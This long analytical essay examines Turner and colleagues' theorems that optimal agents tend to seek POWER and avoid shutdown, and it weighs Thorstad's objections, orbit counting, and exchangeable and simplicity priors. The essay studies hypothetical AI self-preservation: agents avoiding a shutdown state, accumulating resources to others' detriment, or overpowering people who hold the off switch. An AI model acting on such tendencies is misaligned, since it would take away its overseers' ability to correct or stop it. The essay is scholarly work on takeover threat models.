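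Proposition 6.12 is the corresponding result for POWER at γ = 1, and it requires only a copy of the non-dominated long-run outcomes. This condition is easier to satisfy than the one in proposition 6.6 because the paths leading to those outcomes need not match. Turner and colleagues expect many environments to have the required symmetries. For example, if a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, its long-run outcomes divide into three similar sets, one for each room.

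### Avoiding shutdown

A one-state cycle is a state in which the agent can remain for ever. The eight-state environment has four: L1, R1, R2 and End. Corollary 6.14 applies to any environment in which the agent can reach at least two such states. For each of these states x, under most distributions, some outcome other than staying in x for ever is at least as likely to be average-optimal as staying in x. If the agent can reach a third such state, the reverse claim is false.

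The corollary follows from theorem 6.13 if D′ is "stay in x" and D is every other long-run outcome. Swapping x with another one-state cycle turns D′ into part of D. The two sets together contain every long-run outcome, so the condition about shared states holds automatically. The only symmetry needed is between staying in one state forever and staying in another, which holds for any two one-state cycles, whatever their surroundings.

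A second one-state cycle is essential. Suppose the only alternative to shutting down at End were to alternate forever between two states, X and Y. In the orbit of reward functions that give 0 to one state and 1 to every other, End would be strictly better for two (those with the 0 at X or Y), and alternating would be strictly better for only one (with the 0 at End).

Turner and colleagues get from the corollary to shutdown in three steps:

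1. They represent shutdown as a terminal state, which is a one-state cycle.
2. By the corollary, average-optimal policies tend to end up somewhere other than this state, provided other one-state cycles are available.
3. The agent cannot leave a terminal state. To end up anywhere else, it must never enter.

The third step applies only to terminal states. If a robot can stand still forever in the middle of a room, the corollary implies that average-optimal robots tend not to settle there, though they may still cross that spot on the way to another.

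In Pac-Man, the "game over" screen shows the final configuration of the maze, so different deaths lead to different terminal states. If going left means immediate death, it leads to only one terminal state, while the other directions lead to thousands of long-run outcomes. Turner and colleagues conclude that average-optimal policies tend not to go left. The agent may still die eventually, since many of the outcomes it can reach by surviving for now are other "game over" screens.

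This result covers only γ = 1. POWER changes continuously with the discount rate, so an action that seeks strictly more POWER at γ = 1 under a given distribution also does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave the same question about optimal action to future work. Any such result would have to account for the orbit with a single zero, where End beats left even at γ = 0.999.

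### From one half to three quarters

The 2021 theorems guarantee that avoiding End is average-optimal for at least half of every orbit. In an appendix to their 2022 paper, Turner and Tadepalli raise this to three quarters for the eight-state environment. Their general result applies to a set of k one-state cycles when the agent could instead settle in at least n × k others. Ending up outside the set is then average-optimal for at least n times as many members of each orbit as ending up inside it. Here the set contains only End, and the agent could settle in L1, R1 or R2 instead, so n is 3 and the guaranteed share, n/(n + 1), is three quarters.

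The argument uses three swaps, compared with two in Pac-Man: End with L1, End with R1 and End with R2. If avoiding End is not optimal, End must have a strictly higher reward than each of the other three states, and each swap moves that reward to a different one of them.

We can check this figure against the uniform draw, where End's 24% leaves about 76% for avoiding it. The extra percentage point or so comes from alternating between L1 and L2, which the three swaps do not account for.

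Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one in a million reward functions makes it average-optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately. Guaranteeing that figure under the n/(n + 1) limit would take 999,999 other one-state cycles. The number of such cycles depends on what the model counts as a separate state. Thorstad uses this in an example where it is optimal under most reward functions to end up in a large network of harmless states.

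### Where the theorems stop

All these results apply to finite environments where the agent always knows what state it is in, but most real tasks are only partly observable. The definition of a copy also requires an exact match, which Turner and colleagues acknowledge can be hard to satisfy when there is irregular randomness. They suggest that later work study "almost similar" sets of outcomes.

Randomness is a problem even for corollary 6.14, despite its weak symmetry condition. The corollary needs a second state in which the agent can spend all its time in the long run, so the agent must be able to reach that state with certainty. If every route to safety carried a 1% risk of a fatal breakdown, the agent would end up safe with 99% probability and shut down with 1% probability. That mixture is not a one-state cycle, and swapping two states does not turn it into certain shutdown.

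Assuming optimal play can also lead to odd conclusions about power. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with 10^(10^10) actions. At one state, half of the actions lead to one ending and half to another. At a second state, one action leads to a third ending, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. The second state has more POWER for most distributions, because an optimal agent could choose among three endings instead of two. An agent that learns by trial and error would almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so in practice it would have more choice at the first state. Their appendix defines a version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows instead of the optimal one.

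Optimal policies need not seek POWER, even though POWER is average optimal value. In another appendix, Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with POWER of 2/3, under uniform rewards at γ = 1. The first action is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3.

A simple environment reproduces these figures. From the start, the agent can move to X or to Y. At X it can stay or go on to Y, at Y it can stay or go on to Z, and at Z it must stay. An agent at X can still settle in any of the three states, while an agent at Y can settle only in Y or Z. X therefore has more POWER, since the highest of three uniform draws averages 3/4, compared with 2/3 for the highest of two. But X is worth visiting first only if it has the highest reward. If Y or Z has the highest reward, which happens two times out of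 three with independent uniform rewards, the agent reaches that state sooner by going straight to Y.

POWER measures how much reward is achievable on average, while the other count measures how often an action is best. The two agree more reliably when the agent faces a fork, where each action leads to a separate set of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. Theorem 6.13 then covers optimal action, and proposition 6.12 POWER. Turner and colleagues think such forks are fairly common where actions are irreversible.

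### Avoiding shutdown and disempowering humanity

Thorstad's objection to the theorems would stand even if all their conditions held. The argument that power-seeking AI threatens human survival needs a premise he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that many intelligent agents would probably pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. In his view, a theorem about shutdown belongs at a later stage of the argument, where it answers the reply that people could simply switch off an agent that was trying to disempower humanity. It does not show that the agent would try to disempower anyone in the first place.

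Turner and colleagues conjecture a link between the two. For γ close to 1, they expect optimal policies to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why POWER-seeking policies tend to disempower others. The model has only one decision-maker, so any people in it are part of the rules that determine the next state. POWER measures only what the agent can achieve.

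Thorstad considers two arguments for the conjecture. One is that an agent keeps its options open by taking as many resources as possible, which also stops people from using those resources to limit its options. He replies, citing the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, that disempowering people may itself remove options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Even an agent that values its options need not value them enough to cause a catastrophe.

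The other way is to appeal to POWER itself, since the theorems show that agents tend to seek it. Thorstad points out that an agent has POWER whenever it is well placed to achieve its goals, whatever those are. An agent that wants to benefit humanity or save the whales also seeks POWER in this sense. Whether its success would harm anyone depends on its goals, which the theorems don't specify.

Thorstad is right that the theorems do not establish the premise, and Turner and colleagues do not claim they do. The gap is narrower when people control the off switch and the agent can keep running only by overpowering them. He accepts that the argument would succeed if agents saw the full disempowerment of humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown. Whether it is necessary depends on the environment. In the eight-state example, the agent avoids shutdown by walking into either of two rooms, and nobody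 tries to stop it.

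## How the choice of what is permuted changes the count

Turner and colleagues permute rewards among states, so we must decide what to treat as a separate state before counting. That decision can change which option has the higher count.

Suppose a robot can end its day switched off, running in the workshop, or running in the yard, and the three endings have different rewards. Being off is best in one-third of the orbit. A second modeller describes the same robot but also records which of four positions its arm was in when the power went off. There are now six endings, and the robot is off in four of them. There are 720 ways to assign six different rewards to these endings. Each ending is best in 120 of them, so being off is best in 480, or two-thirds of the orbit.

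| What the modeller records | Endings where it is off | Other endings | Share where off is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the robot ends up | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Arm position too, but only when off | 4 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Arm position too, in every ending | 4 | 8 | 1/3 |

When all rewards differ, the share is the number of "off" endings divided by the total number of endings. Extra detail leaves this share unchanged if it splits every ending into the same number of parts, as in the last row. But splitting only the "off" ending turns a two-to-one majority for staying on into a two-to-one majority for switching off.

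All of these counts are correct. The second orbit includes reward functions that give the robot a high reward for being off with its arm raised and none for being off with its arm lowered. If the robot could have a goal like that, those functions belong in the count. But if its goal could never depend on the arm, the four "off" endings must have the same reward, which leaves three rewards to permute, and the share goes back to one-third. Choosing a list of states therefore also means assuming which differences between outcomes a goal can depend on.

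### Dreamland

Thorstad builds an objection on this point. He replaces End in the eight-state environment with a network of states he calls Dreamland. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave Dreamland. Each state stands for some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

Proposition 6.9, the result about keeping options open, now implies that for most distributions over reward functions, entering Dreamland is at least as likely to be optimal as going right, at every discount rate. The same is true of entering Dreamland compared with going left. Dreamland needs only three states for this, provided the agent can stay for ever at D, where it enters. An agent that goes right has to move on from R. From D, the agent can also move to D1 or D2, where it can do everything it could have done in R1 and R2.

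This compares Dreamland with one room at a time. Thorstad's informal conclusion is that agents will tend to enter Dreamland and stay there, which requires Dreamland to beat both rooms together and so takes more states. Suppose Dreamland has 4,000 states, split into 1,000 groups of four, and the agent maximises average reward. Swapping L1, L2, R1 and R2 with the members of any one group moves the best outcome in the rooms into that group. The 1,000 swaps produce sets of reward functions that do not overlap, so Dreamland is average-optimal for at least 1,000/1,001 of every orbit, or about 99.9%.

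Thorstad presents defenders of the theorems with a dilemma. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then Thorstad says the threat is not "durable", because designers could remove it by teaching agents about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the states in Dreamland are and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second answer, but he thinks it gives up the kind of counting used to conclude that agents avoid shutdown. If replacing one shutdown state with thousands would hardly change what an agent does, we cannot conclude much from shutdown being a single state.

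The first answer is hard to believe as a prediction. If an agent's reward is the number of parcels it delivers, it gets no reward in Dreamland, and adding states there won't attract it. The theorem remains true because the orbit of the parcel reward function includes every way of reassigning its rewards to states in Dreamland, but an agent with one of those reward functions would have a goal other than delivering parcels.

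A defender would do better to start from the second answer and permute rewards only among outcomes that make a difference to the agent's goal. If the sheep make no difference, Dreamland is one outcome, however many states it has. L1, R1 and R2 are still three outcomes if the agent can accomplish different things in each. Avoiding Dreamland is then average-optimal for at least three quarters of every orbit, the same fraction as for avoiding End. On this view, avoiding shutdown is average-optimal for most of each orbit because shutdown leaves fewer differences for a goal to depend on, however many states represent it.

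I think this answers the dilemma, but at a price.

The defender has to say which differences matter to agents' goals, because the environment's symmetries do not determine this. If goals depend only on whether the agent is running, there are two outcomes and the count is one to one. To get a lopsided count, the defender must assume that goals often depend on what happens in the rooms and seldom on the details of shutdown. That assumption is plausible for a delivery robot, but it is a claim about goals and needs separate evidence.

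### States, observations and actions

The count also depended on what was permuted when Turner extended his results beyond Markov decision processes. The permutation argument requires only a finite list of outcomes and an agent that maximises expected utility over them. These outcomes can be complete histories instead of states, and Turner compared several kinds of outcome in a single environment.

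In this environment the agent sees a black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel at the first step, it "dies": it goes on choosing pixels, but its choices no longer affect what it sees. The comparison is between dying and flipping the second pixel, which leaves the agent in control. With an image of four pixels, the counts are:

| What utility depends on | Outcomes after dying | Outcomes after flipping pixel 2 | Share for which pixel 2 is at least as good |
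|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | 1 | 8 | at least 8/9 |
| Sequence of observations | 1 | 4^49 | all but about 1 in 3 × 10^29 |
| Sequence of actions and observations | 4^49 | 4^49 | at least 1/2 |

For the first row, Turner models the environment as a Markov decision process in which the agent stays forever in the last state it reaches, so only that state affects its average reward. He counts 16 final states for a surviving agent, one for each possible image, and gets a share of 16/17. However, exactly one pixel flips at every step, so after 50 steps the image must differ from the original in an even number of pixels. Only eight images do, which lowers the guaranteed share to 8/9.

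In the second row, utility can depend on the whole sequence of images. Dying leaves only one possible sequence. A surviving agent has 49 choices left, each with four possible results, and every series of choices produces a different sequence. The sequence after death can swap utilities with any of these, so the factor n is 4^49. With an image of 100 by 100 pixels, n would be 10^196.

The effect occurs even without death. Suppose one first action leaves only two pixels working, while another leaves all 10,000. The first allows 2^49 sequences, or about 5.6 × 10^14. The second allows enough sequences to form about 1.8 × 10^181 separate copies of that set (Turner's figure is 10^182, a slight overcount).

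The tendency disappears in the third row, where utility can also depend on which pixels the agent chose, even if the choice had no effect. A dead agent still makes 49 choices, so there are as many histories after dying as after surviving, and a single permutation swaps the two sets. In every orbit, exactly as many members strictly favour dying as strictly favour flipping the second pixel. Turner says optimal behaviour for such goals looks like random twitching. His argument covers deterministic environments, and he expected much the same in random ones but did not prove it.

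More detailed outcomes don't always strengthen the tendency, though the first two rows might suggest they do. Recording observations adds detail only for the surviving agent, since a dead agent's choices don't affect what it sees. Recording actions also adds detail after death, because the dead agent's futile choices then count as different outcomes, and this is enough to make the numbers equal.

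Turner points out that including the agent's previous action in its next observation turns the third case into the second. Showing the last pixel chosen in a small display would therefore remove the tendency from the count over observation sequences, even if death left the agent just as powerless over the rest of the image.

Many utility functions over actions and observations ignore the actions. The second row covers only these functions, and nearly all members of their orbits there favour survival. They do not produce a majority in the third row because permuting complete histories turns a function that ignores actions into many that depend on them. The count therefore depends as much on which functions the permutations can produce as on the starting function.

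### Goals that designers would specify

A set of reward functions is closed under permutation if it contains every permutation of each of its members. Such a set contains either all or none of any given orbit. The set of all reward functions is closed, but the set of reward functions that people would write down probably is not.

Turner raised this problem with his own theorems. Designers reward features they can observe, such as dots eaten in Pac-Man, a touchdown scored in football, or a Rubik's cube solved by a robot hand. If we shuffled the Rubik's cube rewards among all configurations of the hand and cube, almost every resulting reward function would reward a set of configurations that no simple rule describes. In an environment with a trillion states, nobody can choose each state's reward separately.

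Turner and Tadepalli's definition already leaves out functions that are not permitted, and Turner found that the result can hold even if the permitted set is not closed. If n swaps would prove an n-fold claim for the full orbit, the proof still works for the permitted set as long as, whenever a permitted function strictly favours A, all n of its swapped versions are also permitted.

Pac-Man gives a small example. With utilities in the order death, cherry, apple, suppose the permitted functions are

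{(10, 5, 0), (5, 10, 0), (0, 5, 10)}.

Half the orbit is missing, so the set is not closed under permutation. Only the first function favours death, and both of its swapped versions are in the set, so the functions that favour survival still outnumber it two to one. If designers ruled out one of those versions, the count would be one to one. If they ruled out both, only the function that favours death would remain.

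For each permitted function that favours death, the condition requires that its partners, the swapped versions, are permitted too. It requires no partners for functions that favour survival, so permitting more of them cannot break it. If designers would never specify a goal that favours death, the condition holds automatically, but then the permutations add nothing to what we already knew about the designers. If they deliberately reward shutdown and would never specify the swapped versions, the condition fails. Turner thought that the ways people specify objectives are expressive enough for the condition to hold in the appropriate situations. He supported this with worked examples, but these do not show how often it holds for reward functions in use.

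### Permuting feature weights

Another approach is to permute something that designers do vary. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of k features of the state:

R(s) = α1 f1(s) + α2 f2(s) + … + αk fk(s).

Permuting the weights α gives a reward that depends on the same features. For example, a reward that values iron more than coal becomes one that values coal more than iron, which a designer might also want.

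In one of Turner's examples, an agent can go left and settle on a blank square or a triangle, or go right and settle on a blank square, a circle or a star. If the five squares have five different rewards, the best one is on the right in three-fifths of the arrangements. If the reward depends only on the shape, there are three weights to permute. When the weights differ and at least one is positive, the best shape is on the right in two-thirds of the arrangements. When all three are negative, the agent does best on a blank square, which it can reach on either side. Going right is therefore at least as good as going left for at least two-thirds of every orbit of weights.

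Permuting feature weights instead of states can also weaken the tendency. If the only features are "alive" and "dead", there are two weights to swap and the count is one to one, even where a count over states gives a thousand to one. This makes the defender's answer to Dreamland exact, because a feature that is constant throughout Dreamland makes it a single outcome. But the answer depends heavily on the other features in the list.

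Some symmetries between states disappear when the reward depends on features. In one example, the features are an agent's coordinates, x and y. Going left leads to (−1, 0) and then (−1, −1), while going right leads to (1, 0) and then (1, 1). A permutation of states can exchange the two sides. But the only way to permute the weights is to swap those on x and y, and that does not turn the left side into the right.

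If the two weights are equal, the orbit has only one member. Left is better when both weights are −1 and right is better when both are +1, so no "most" claim holds in either direction.

Turner rules out such cases by requiring that swapping the states and then reading off their features give the same result as reading off the features and then relabelling them. The shapes meet this condition when the triangle and circle are swapped, but the coordinates fail it when left and right are swapped, because that reverses the sign of x, which relabelling x and y cannot do.

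Turner also considers the strategy game StarCraft II, played against a fixed opponent, with a reward that is a weighted sum of the resources the agent holds at the end. If all the weights are negative, he expects training to produce an agent that throws its resources away and is then indifferent to losing. Permuting negative weights leaves them negative, so no reward function in that orbit favours power-seeking. If any weight is positive, he expects a well-trained agent to gather that resource, which requires surviving. The outcome therefore depends mainly on whether any weight is positive, and permuting the weights does not change that. Turner acknowledges that the formal analysis adds little to informal reasoning here.

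### A parallel in the theory of search

Mathematicians studying search algorithms worked with closure under permutation two decades before the power-seeking theorems. Their results are a useful parallel, although they concern a different question.

In the setting of the original no-free-lunch theorem, an unknown function gives each point in a finite set X a value from a finite set Y. An algorithm inspects the points one at a time, without repeats, and can use the values it has found to choose the next point. Its performance depends only on the sequence of values it finds. The theorem states that all such algorithms have the same average performance over all possible functions.

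Schumacher, Vose and Whitley sharpened the no-free-lunch theorem in 2001. They showed that when all functions in a set have the same weight, all algorithms have equal average performance on every measure if and only if the set is closed under permutation (Igel and Toussaint, 2004, *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*).

Suppose one of three points has value 1 and the others have value 0, so the possible functions are 100, 010 and 001. One algorithm inspects the points from left to right and another from right to left. Each needs two inspections on average to find the 1. If we remove 001, the set is no longer closed under permutation, and the averages become 1.5 for left to right and 2.5 for right to left. Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, also studies algorithms that differ only in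 the order of inspection, and asks when the theorem's uniform average stops reflecting benchmark results.

Igel and Toussaint (2003), in *On classes of functions for which No Free Lunch results hold*, work out how many sets are closed. Two functions belong to the same orbit exactly when each value occurs equally often in both. An orbit therefore corresponds to a way of dividing |X| points among |Y| values, where |X| and |Y| are the sizes of the two sets. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the number of orbits is

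C(|X| + |Y| − 1, |X|).

A closed set is a union of orbits, so with k orbits there are 2^k − 1 non-empty closed sets. There are |Y|^|X| functions, so there are 2^(|Y|^|X|) − 1 non-empty sets of functions.

With three points and two values, the eight functions form four orbits:

- {000}
- {100, 010, 001}
- {110, 101, 011}
- {111}

This gives 2^4 − 1 = 15 closed sets out of 2^8 − 1 = 255, or about 6%. With eight points and two values there are nine orbits and 511 closed sets, but about 1.2 × 10^77 sets in total. The fraction of sets that are closed is then about 4 × 10^−75, which Igel and Toussaint round to 10^−74.

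These figures weight every set of functions equally, but nobody chooses a class of problems by drawing a set at random. Igel and Toussaint recognise that the closed sets might be the ones that matter in practice. They respond that many real problems limit how sharply values can change between neighbouring points. If that limit is smaller than the difference between the highest and lowest values of some function in the set, the set cannot be closed, because some permutation of that function would put those two values next to each other and exceed the limit.

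Some reward functions are smooth in this way, such as a reward that rises steadily as a robot approaches its target, but others are not. For example, the reward functions that give 1 for reaching a single target state and 0 elsewhere form a complete orbit if any state can be the target. A designer who trains a robot to reach any position a user names might permit all of these functions. We therefore have to check whether the set is closed under permutation for each class of goals.

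Closure also has different consequences in the two theories. Search algorithms perform equally on every measure if and only if the set of functions is closed. For power-seeking, closure lets a difference in the number of options show up as a majority, but the majority can survive without it, as in the set of three Pac-Man functions. The rarity of closed sets therefore does not refute the orbit results. Igel and Toussaint similarly caution that when a set is not closed, some measure will separate the search algorithms, but this does not tell us by how much.

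Their 2004 paper also covers functions that are not equally likely. In that case, algorithms perform equally on every measure if and only if any two functions in the same orbit have the same probability. It is not enough for the set of functions to be closed under permutation, because some permutations of a function could still be far more likely than others.

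## What the count still assumes about likelihood

The members of an orbit may be unequally likely in the theory of power-seeking too, because people may be more likely to specify some reward functions than others. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote to their definition of "most", which gives each member the same weight (the counting measure). They nevertheless write in their discussion section that, without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to make power-seeking optimal wherever the theorems apply. That expectation requires probabilities as well as a count.

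### The equivalent claim about probability

An exchangeable prior is a probability distribution over reward functions that stays the same when the states are permuted. Drawing each state's reward independently from one distribution gives an exchangeable prior, but a prior can be exchangeable without independence. Suppose one state, picked uniformly at random, has reward 1 and all others have reward 0. If we learn that R1 has reward 1, we know that every other state has reward 0, so the rewards are not independent. The prior is still exchangeable because each state was equally likely to be picked.

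As before, S_A is the set of functions that strictly favour A and S_B the set that strictly favour B. For a set of functions that is closed under permutation, these two statements are equivalent:

- In every orbit, at least n times as many members strictly favour B as strictly favour A.
- Under every exchangeable prior, strictly favouring B is at least n times as probable as strictly favouring A.

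To get from the count to the probabilities, draw a function u from an exchangeable prior and then shuffle its values among the states, with every permutation equally likely. The shuffle does not change the overall distribution, because the prior is exchangeable. Once we know u, the shuffled function is equally likely to be any member of u's orbit, since the same number of permutations produces each member. Let b(u) be the share of u's orbit that strictly favours B, and a(u) the share that strictly favours A. Then

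P(S_B) = E[b(u)] and P(S_A) = E[a(u)],

where E is the average over draws of u. By assumption b(u) ≥ n × a(u) for every u, and averaging both sides gives P(S_B) ≥ n × P(S_A).

The other direction uses a prior that gives equal probability to every member of any one orbit and probability 0 to every other function. This prior is exchangeable because permutations only rearrange the orbit's members. The ratio of the two probabilities equals the ratio of the two counts, so the inequality for this prior is the inequality for the orbit. The same argument applies to every orbit, which completes the proof.

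Suppose Pac-Man can end in death, cherry or apple, and the utilities of these endings are equally likely to be (10, 5, 0) or (10, 10, 0), with every arrangement of each list equally likely. Survival is strictly better than death in two-thirds of the first list's orbit and one-third of the second's, which averages to a probability of 1/2. Death is strictly better in one-third of the first orbit and none of the second, which averages to 1/6. The ratio is three to one, above the guaranteed two to one.

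A prior over reward functions specifies which reward values occur and which states they go to. An exchangeable prior can have any distribution over the values, which may be large or small, mostly equal or all different. However, it must make every arrangement of a given list of values across the states equally likely. Orbit theorems therefore don't require choosing a single distribution over goals, but any forecast based on them still assumes this symmetry between states.

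For the pixel-flipping environment with a 100-by-100 image, Turner put the chance of randomly picking the same atom in the universe twice in a row at about 10^117 times the chance that a utility function favours dying. The theorem alone does not support a comparison of this kind, which also requires a prior. The prior does not have to be uniform over all utility functions, and any exchangeable prior over the possible sequences of images is enough.

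### When symmetry is a reasonable assumption

One argument for an exchangeable prior gives different results depending on how the states are listed. The argument is that someone who knows nothing about the agent's goal has no reason to treat one state differently from another. In the earlier robot example, symmetry among the three endings gives "off" a one-third chance of being best, while symmetry among the six endings that include arm positions gives it two-thirds. The argument seems to support both priors equally. Philosophers have long known this as a problem for the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when nothing distinguishes them.

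The proofs do not always need a fully symmetric prior. If a single permutation φ turns every function that favours A into one that favours B, the prior only needs to stay the same under φ. In the eight-state environment, the comparison between right and left uses a permutation that swaps the two rooms. Any prior that stays the same under this swap makes right at least as likely to be optimal as left, regardless of the distribution it gives End's reward.

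The claim about avoiding shutdown needs a stronger assumption. The three-to-one result for average reward comes from swapping End with L1, R1 and R2 in turn, so the prior must treat being shut down like being in any of those three states. People who build a machine with an off switch seldom think of "off" as just another state. They may be right to treat it differently, but that doesn't establish whether the true ratio is higher or lower than three to one. It could be well above three to one if designers rarely reward shutdown, or below one if they deliberately train the agent to accept it.

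### A prior and its permutations

Many of the 2021 theorems count the relabelled versions of a prior over reward functions (its orbit) instead of those of a single reward function. Relabelling leaves an exchangeable prior unchanged, so that prior is the only member of its orbit, and a claim about most of the orbit is a claim about that prior. For any other prior, the theorem can hold even if that prior is in the minority for which the claim fails.

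Suppose somebody thinks that exactly one Pac-Man ending has utility 1 and the others 0, and that the valuable ending is death with probability 0.8, the cherry with probability 0.1 and the apple with probability 0.1. The orbit has three members:

| Prior | Death has utility 1 | Cherry has utility 1 | Apple has utility 1 | Chance that survival is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one this person holds | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 20% |
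| After swapping death and cherry | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 90% |
| After swapping death and apple | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 90% |

Survival is more likely than death to be optimal under two of the three priors, as the theorem requires. Someone who holds the prior in the first row should still expect death to be optimal, at odds of four to one. The other two priors are held by people who think Pac-Man is probably after a fruit, which gives the person with the first prior no reason to change their mind.

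The table would be relevant to somebody who trusted the numbers 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 but had no idea which ending each belonged to. Averaging the three rows gives each ending a probability of one-third, an exchangeable prior. Survival is then optimal with probability two-thirds, but people do not form their beliefs by drawing at random from an orbit.

### How much inequality the count can absorb

A prior that is only roughly symmetric still gives a guarantee. Suppose n permutations φ1, …, φn turn every function that favours A into one that favours B, and that their results do not overlap, as in the proof of the n-fold count. Write p(u) for the probability of u, and suppose that each permuted version has at least 1/K of the original's probability:

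p(φi·u) ≥ p(u)/K for every u in S_A and every i.

For a prior with finitely many possible functions, adding up the probabilities of all the permuted versions gives

P(S_B) ≥ Σ_i Σ_u p(φi·u) ≥ n × Σ_u p(u)/K = (n/K) × P(S_A),

where u runs over S_A and i from 1 to n. The guaranteed ratio falls from n to n/K. (For continuous priors, the same argument works with probability densities.) By the same algebra as for the n/(n + 1) limit, B is at least as good as A with probability at least n/(n + K).

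| n | K | Guaranteed ratio of B to A | B at least as good with probability at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 500 | 50 | 10 | 90.9% |
| 500 | 5,000 | 0.1 | 9.1% |

The first row is the prior just described, where death is eight times as likely as either fruit to be the valuable ending. Survival has a probability of exactly 20% under this prior, the guaranteed minimum, so the bound cannot be improved in general. When K exceeds n, the bound no longer guarantees that B is at least as likely as A. B may still be more likely, because the bound leaves out every function in S_B that the permutations do not produce, and some of those may be very probable.

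A large n can make up for large differences in probability, but K also grows when a permutation moves many states. Suppose the rewards are independent, and no reward value is more than r times as probable at one state as at another. A permutation that moves m states then changes a function's probability by a factor of at most r^m. With r = 2, swapping End with R1 moves two states, so K can be as large as 4, which exceeds the n = 3 of the shutdown result. Exchanging the two rooms moves six states, so K can be 64 while n is 1. These are worst cases, but they show that mild differences between states can remove the guarantee.

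Thorstad gives an example in which K is very large. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the values gives a person who enjoys robbing old ladies, but he doubts that he could easily have become that person, even with different parents and a different upbringing. He then adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500. Three harmful outcomes could now swap values with helping, so the count is three to one in favour of harm, but his chance of wanting to do harm has hardly changed.

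We can put this in terms of the bound by letting K differ between permutations. If the i-th permuted version has at least 1/K_i of the original's probability, the guaranteed ratio is

1/K1 + 1/K2 + … + 1/Kn.

If each of the three swapped value functions is one ten-thousandth as probable as the original, the guaranteed ratio of harm to help is 3 to 10,000. Adding more terrible outcomes raises n, but the ratio changes little if each new swap is as improbable as the others. Thorstad thinks much the same holds for a superintelligent agent that values being shut down, because even imperfect moral learning would make many of the swapped values unlikely. The example shows that K can be large for a person with ordinary moral views, but the size of K for a trained network depends on measurable biases in training, which the example does not cover.

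### Simplicity priors

A simplicity prior is one natural way to make goals unequally likely. A prior based on Kolmogorov complexity gives each reward function a probability of roughly 2^(−length), where length is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes the function. Simple goals such as "reach this square" therefore get far more weight than goals with a separate arbitrary number for every state.

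Turner argued in 2021 that such a prior cannot remove power-seeking goals altogether, and his argument gives a lower limit on their relative probability. If the instructions for finding and applying a suitable permutation take c bits, the permuted function is at least about 2^(−c) times as probable as the original. This is the bound above with n = 1 and K = 2^c. With c = 20, power-seeking functions are guaranteed at least about a millionth of the probability of the others.

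Turner called the bound weak. He expected the true ratio to be much higher because many power-seeking reward functions have short programs that do not permute another function, and because many different permutations would work. He could not prove a probability of one half because the functions that do not favour power-seeking might be especially short to write in some programming languages.

Later that year, a reader of Turner's pixel-flipping post asked whether his results would "go out the window" under a simplicity prior. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the 2021 paper, answered that the theorems were about how many reward functions there are, and that reading them as probabilities meant using a uniform distribution. He still expected the conclusion to hold under a simplicity prior. He argued that for every reward function that does not favour power-seeking, there are N that do, each more complex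 by at most a small constant. If that were right, K would stay fixed while n grew to N, and a large environment would give a strong guarantee.

Another commenter objected that a program also has to specify which of the N permutations to apply. If this takes m bits, each permuted function loses a factor of 2^m in probability. There are N possibilities to tell apart, so m cannot in general be smaller than log2 N. Shah accepted the correction and changed the extra complexity to a constant plus a term of order log N. With c bits for the constant and log2 N for the name of the permutation, the guaranteed ratio is

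N × 2^(−c − log2 N) = 2^(−c).

The N has cancelled, leaving the same guarantee as a single permutation.

The pixel-flipping environment illustrates the cancellation. With a four-pixel image, N is 4^49, the number of image sequences available to a surviving agent. Naming one of them takes two bits for each of the agent's 49 remaining choices, or 98 bits in all, and 2^98 = N. Some sequences have shorter names, such as "always flip the second pixel", but giving short names to some means giving longer names to others. If no name is the beginning of another, so that a program can tell where each one ends, then by Kraft's inequality the sum of 2^(−length) over all names is at most 1, so no system of names can raise the guaranteed ratio above 2^(−c).

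Shah still thought the correction mattered little, since the corrected bound put the likelihood of power-seeking only slightly below that of the alternative and was probably loose. The commenter replied that c could be large. To check whether a permutation is suitable, the program has to contain a description of the environment, which would take well over 100 bits for even a very simple Markov decision process. The guaranteed ratio would then be below 2^(−100). Shah retracted his original claim but left the paragraph in place with a note that it was wrong. He added that similar results probably held in practice, though the case for them was weaker than he had thought and the effect probably smaller.

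The commenter said this showed only that the proof sketch gave no useful lower limit on the probability of power-seeking functions, not that such functions are improbable. Turner pointed out that the setting was wider than Markov decision processes and that simple utility functions can make any sequence of actions optimal. For example, a function can give 1 if the agent takes a particular action at a particular step after a particular history, and 0 otherwise. He concluded that simplicity priors would not qualitatively change his result for goals over actions and observations. But the count for those goals was already one to one, so his reply does not restore a majority for survival in the cases where there was one.

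The probability that a goal favors survival depends on the language used to describe goals. Suppose a game has one ending in which the agent dies and 1,024 in which it survives, and the goal is always to reach one particular ending. In one language, death is written "0", and each of the other endings is written "1" followed by ten more bits. Death then has probability 2^(−1), or 1/2, and the surviving endings together have probability 1,024 × 2^(−11), which is also 1/2. In a second language, all 1,025 endings have names of the same length, so survival is 1,024 times as likely as death.

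Requiring the language to express every computable function does not help. From any such language, we can build a new one in which a program outputs a chosen reward function that favours shutdown if any of its first ten bits is 1. If all ten are 0, the remaining bits are read as a program in the old language. The new language can still express everything the old one could, using ten more bits, but the chosen function has a probability of at least 99.9%. The same construction works for a function that favours survival. To predict goals from simplicity, we need to know what is simple for the process that produces them.

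### Gallow's random desires

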